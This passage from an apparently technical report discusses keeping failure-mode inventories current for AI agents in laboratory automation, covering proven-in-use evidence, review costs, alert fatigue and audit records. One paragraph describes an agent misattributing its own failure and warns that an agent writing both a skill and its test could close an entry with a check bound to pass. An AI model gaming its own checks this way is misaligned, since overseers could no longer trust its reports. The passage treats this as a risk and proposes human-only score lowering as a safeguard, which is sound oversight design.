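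Safety engineers already ask for this kind of record when they want to rely on a product's past use. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a recommendation for the two most demanding safety levels in IEC 61508, an international standard. The recommended evidence is a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. One station running day and night would need 114 years to reach a million hours. A laboratory that changes its model every few months cannot meet the recommendation for any one version, so it has to carry over some evidence from earlier versions and state how much it discounts that evidence.

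Frequent edits also leave fewer runs for each version of the prompt. If staff revised the prompt five times during the 500 runs, each version would have about 100, which is too few to compare the versions. Grouping small edits into one monthly release would help.

### Production systems that change between assessments

Factories with reprogrammable machines face the same difficulty. Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock (2026), in *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, review 95 papers on risk analysis for automated production. Traditional machines do one job and rarely get new software, so engineers assess them once, before use. Each update to a software-defined machine can change its behaviour, and Morozov and colleagues conclude that engineers have to repeat the risk analysis before every update.

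In the manuscript of a review of 92 papers, the reviewers rate 15 groups of methods against 13 features of modern production systems. They doubt that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can keep up with these systems. It works for many kinds of component, but it is usually manual, relies on experts and doesn't scale well. They don't credit it with handling AI components or machines that users reconfigure. They give fault injection the highest rating for AI components because engineers can try it on a system whose workings they can't analyse, although it can never cover every possible fault. The ratings draw on the reviewers' own knowledge as well as the papers, and only five of the papers helped to answer the question about AI.

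According to the review, a laboratory also can't simply look up its failure rates, because published figures for components are averages over many operating conditions and rarely distinguish one failure mode from another. A handbook may give the failure rate of temperature sensors but not how often they read low, which was the failure that mattered in the overheated reactor. More detailed risk models need more of this missing data, so a dynamic fault tree with guessed inputs may be no more accurate than a simple one. For most agent entries, the laboratory's own logs will be the best available source of failure rates.

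Some methods in the review generate FMEA tables and fault trees from a computer model of the system, so an engineer can update the model and produce a new table. This would save a lot of copying, but if the model omits a shared thermocouple, every table will omit it too.

### What continual updating costs

Suppose an inventory has 60 entries, and each edit to the agent's prompt reopens 20 of them for a 15-minute review. That is five hours per edit, or 260 hours a year with weekly edits. Westgard estimates that a full FMEA takes about 96 staff hours, so the laboratory could do two a year in less time. Continual updating makes sense only if most reopened entries go through an automatic test first and a person reviews those whose results have changed.

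Without such a filter, people will start to dismiss the alerts. No study seems to have examined alert fatigue in failure inventories directly, but the German radiotherapy department had a similar problem. When the reporting screen showed too many failure modes, staff saved time by skipping the list and choosing "create a new issue", which left the safety officer to match the reports by hand. Kornek and colleagues needed 304 reports to find 16 new failure modes, or about 19 reports for each.

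Under-reporting causes the opposite problem, because a month with few reports looks safe. The German department received 0.6 reports per 1,000 treatment sessions, which Kornek and colleagues considered too low compared with the 1.3 recorded by another radiotherapy service. Their rule of never lowering a score is a sensible safeguard when voluntary reports are the only evidence. If a laboratory applied it for years, though, every score would stay the same or rise, and the inventory would gradually become less useful for setting priorities. Logs that count every run can justify lowering a score, but people still have to report events the logs can't capture, such as a technician catching a falling vial.

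An agent may misdiagnose its own failures, so letting it edit the inventory could introduce errors, even though it would save time. The microscope agent attributed the jammed positioner's effects to epoxy, and an automatic entry would have recorded epoxy as the cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that modify themselves, reports that contaminated material can persist through later rounds of changes, and that tests a system writes for itself can favour changes that do worse under independent evaluation. An agent that wrote both a new skill and its test could close the inventory entry with a check that the skill was bound to pass.

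A reasonable compromise is to let software add evidence, reopen entries and raise scores, but let only the owner lower scores, change causes or close entries. Raising a score unnecessarily wastes some of the owner's time, which is less serious than lowering one without justification, since that could remove a safeguard.

Finally, auditors need a fixed record of what the laboratory knew on a given date. A hazard register reviewed annually provides this because it has one version for the whole year, but a live inventory may change twice in a day. The laboratory can keep every old version, record who made each change, and freeze a signed copy every month and before each new model goes into use. After an accident, investigators could then see whether the inventory already listed the failure, which evidence supported its score, and whether somebody had reopened the entry without finishing the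 review.
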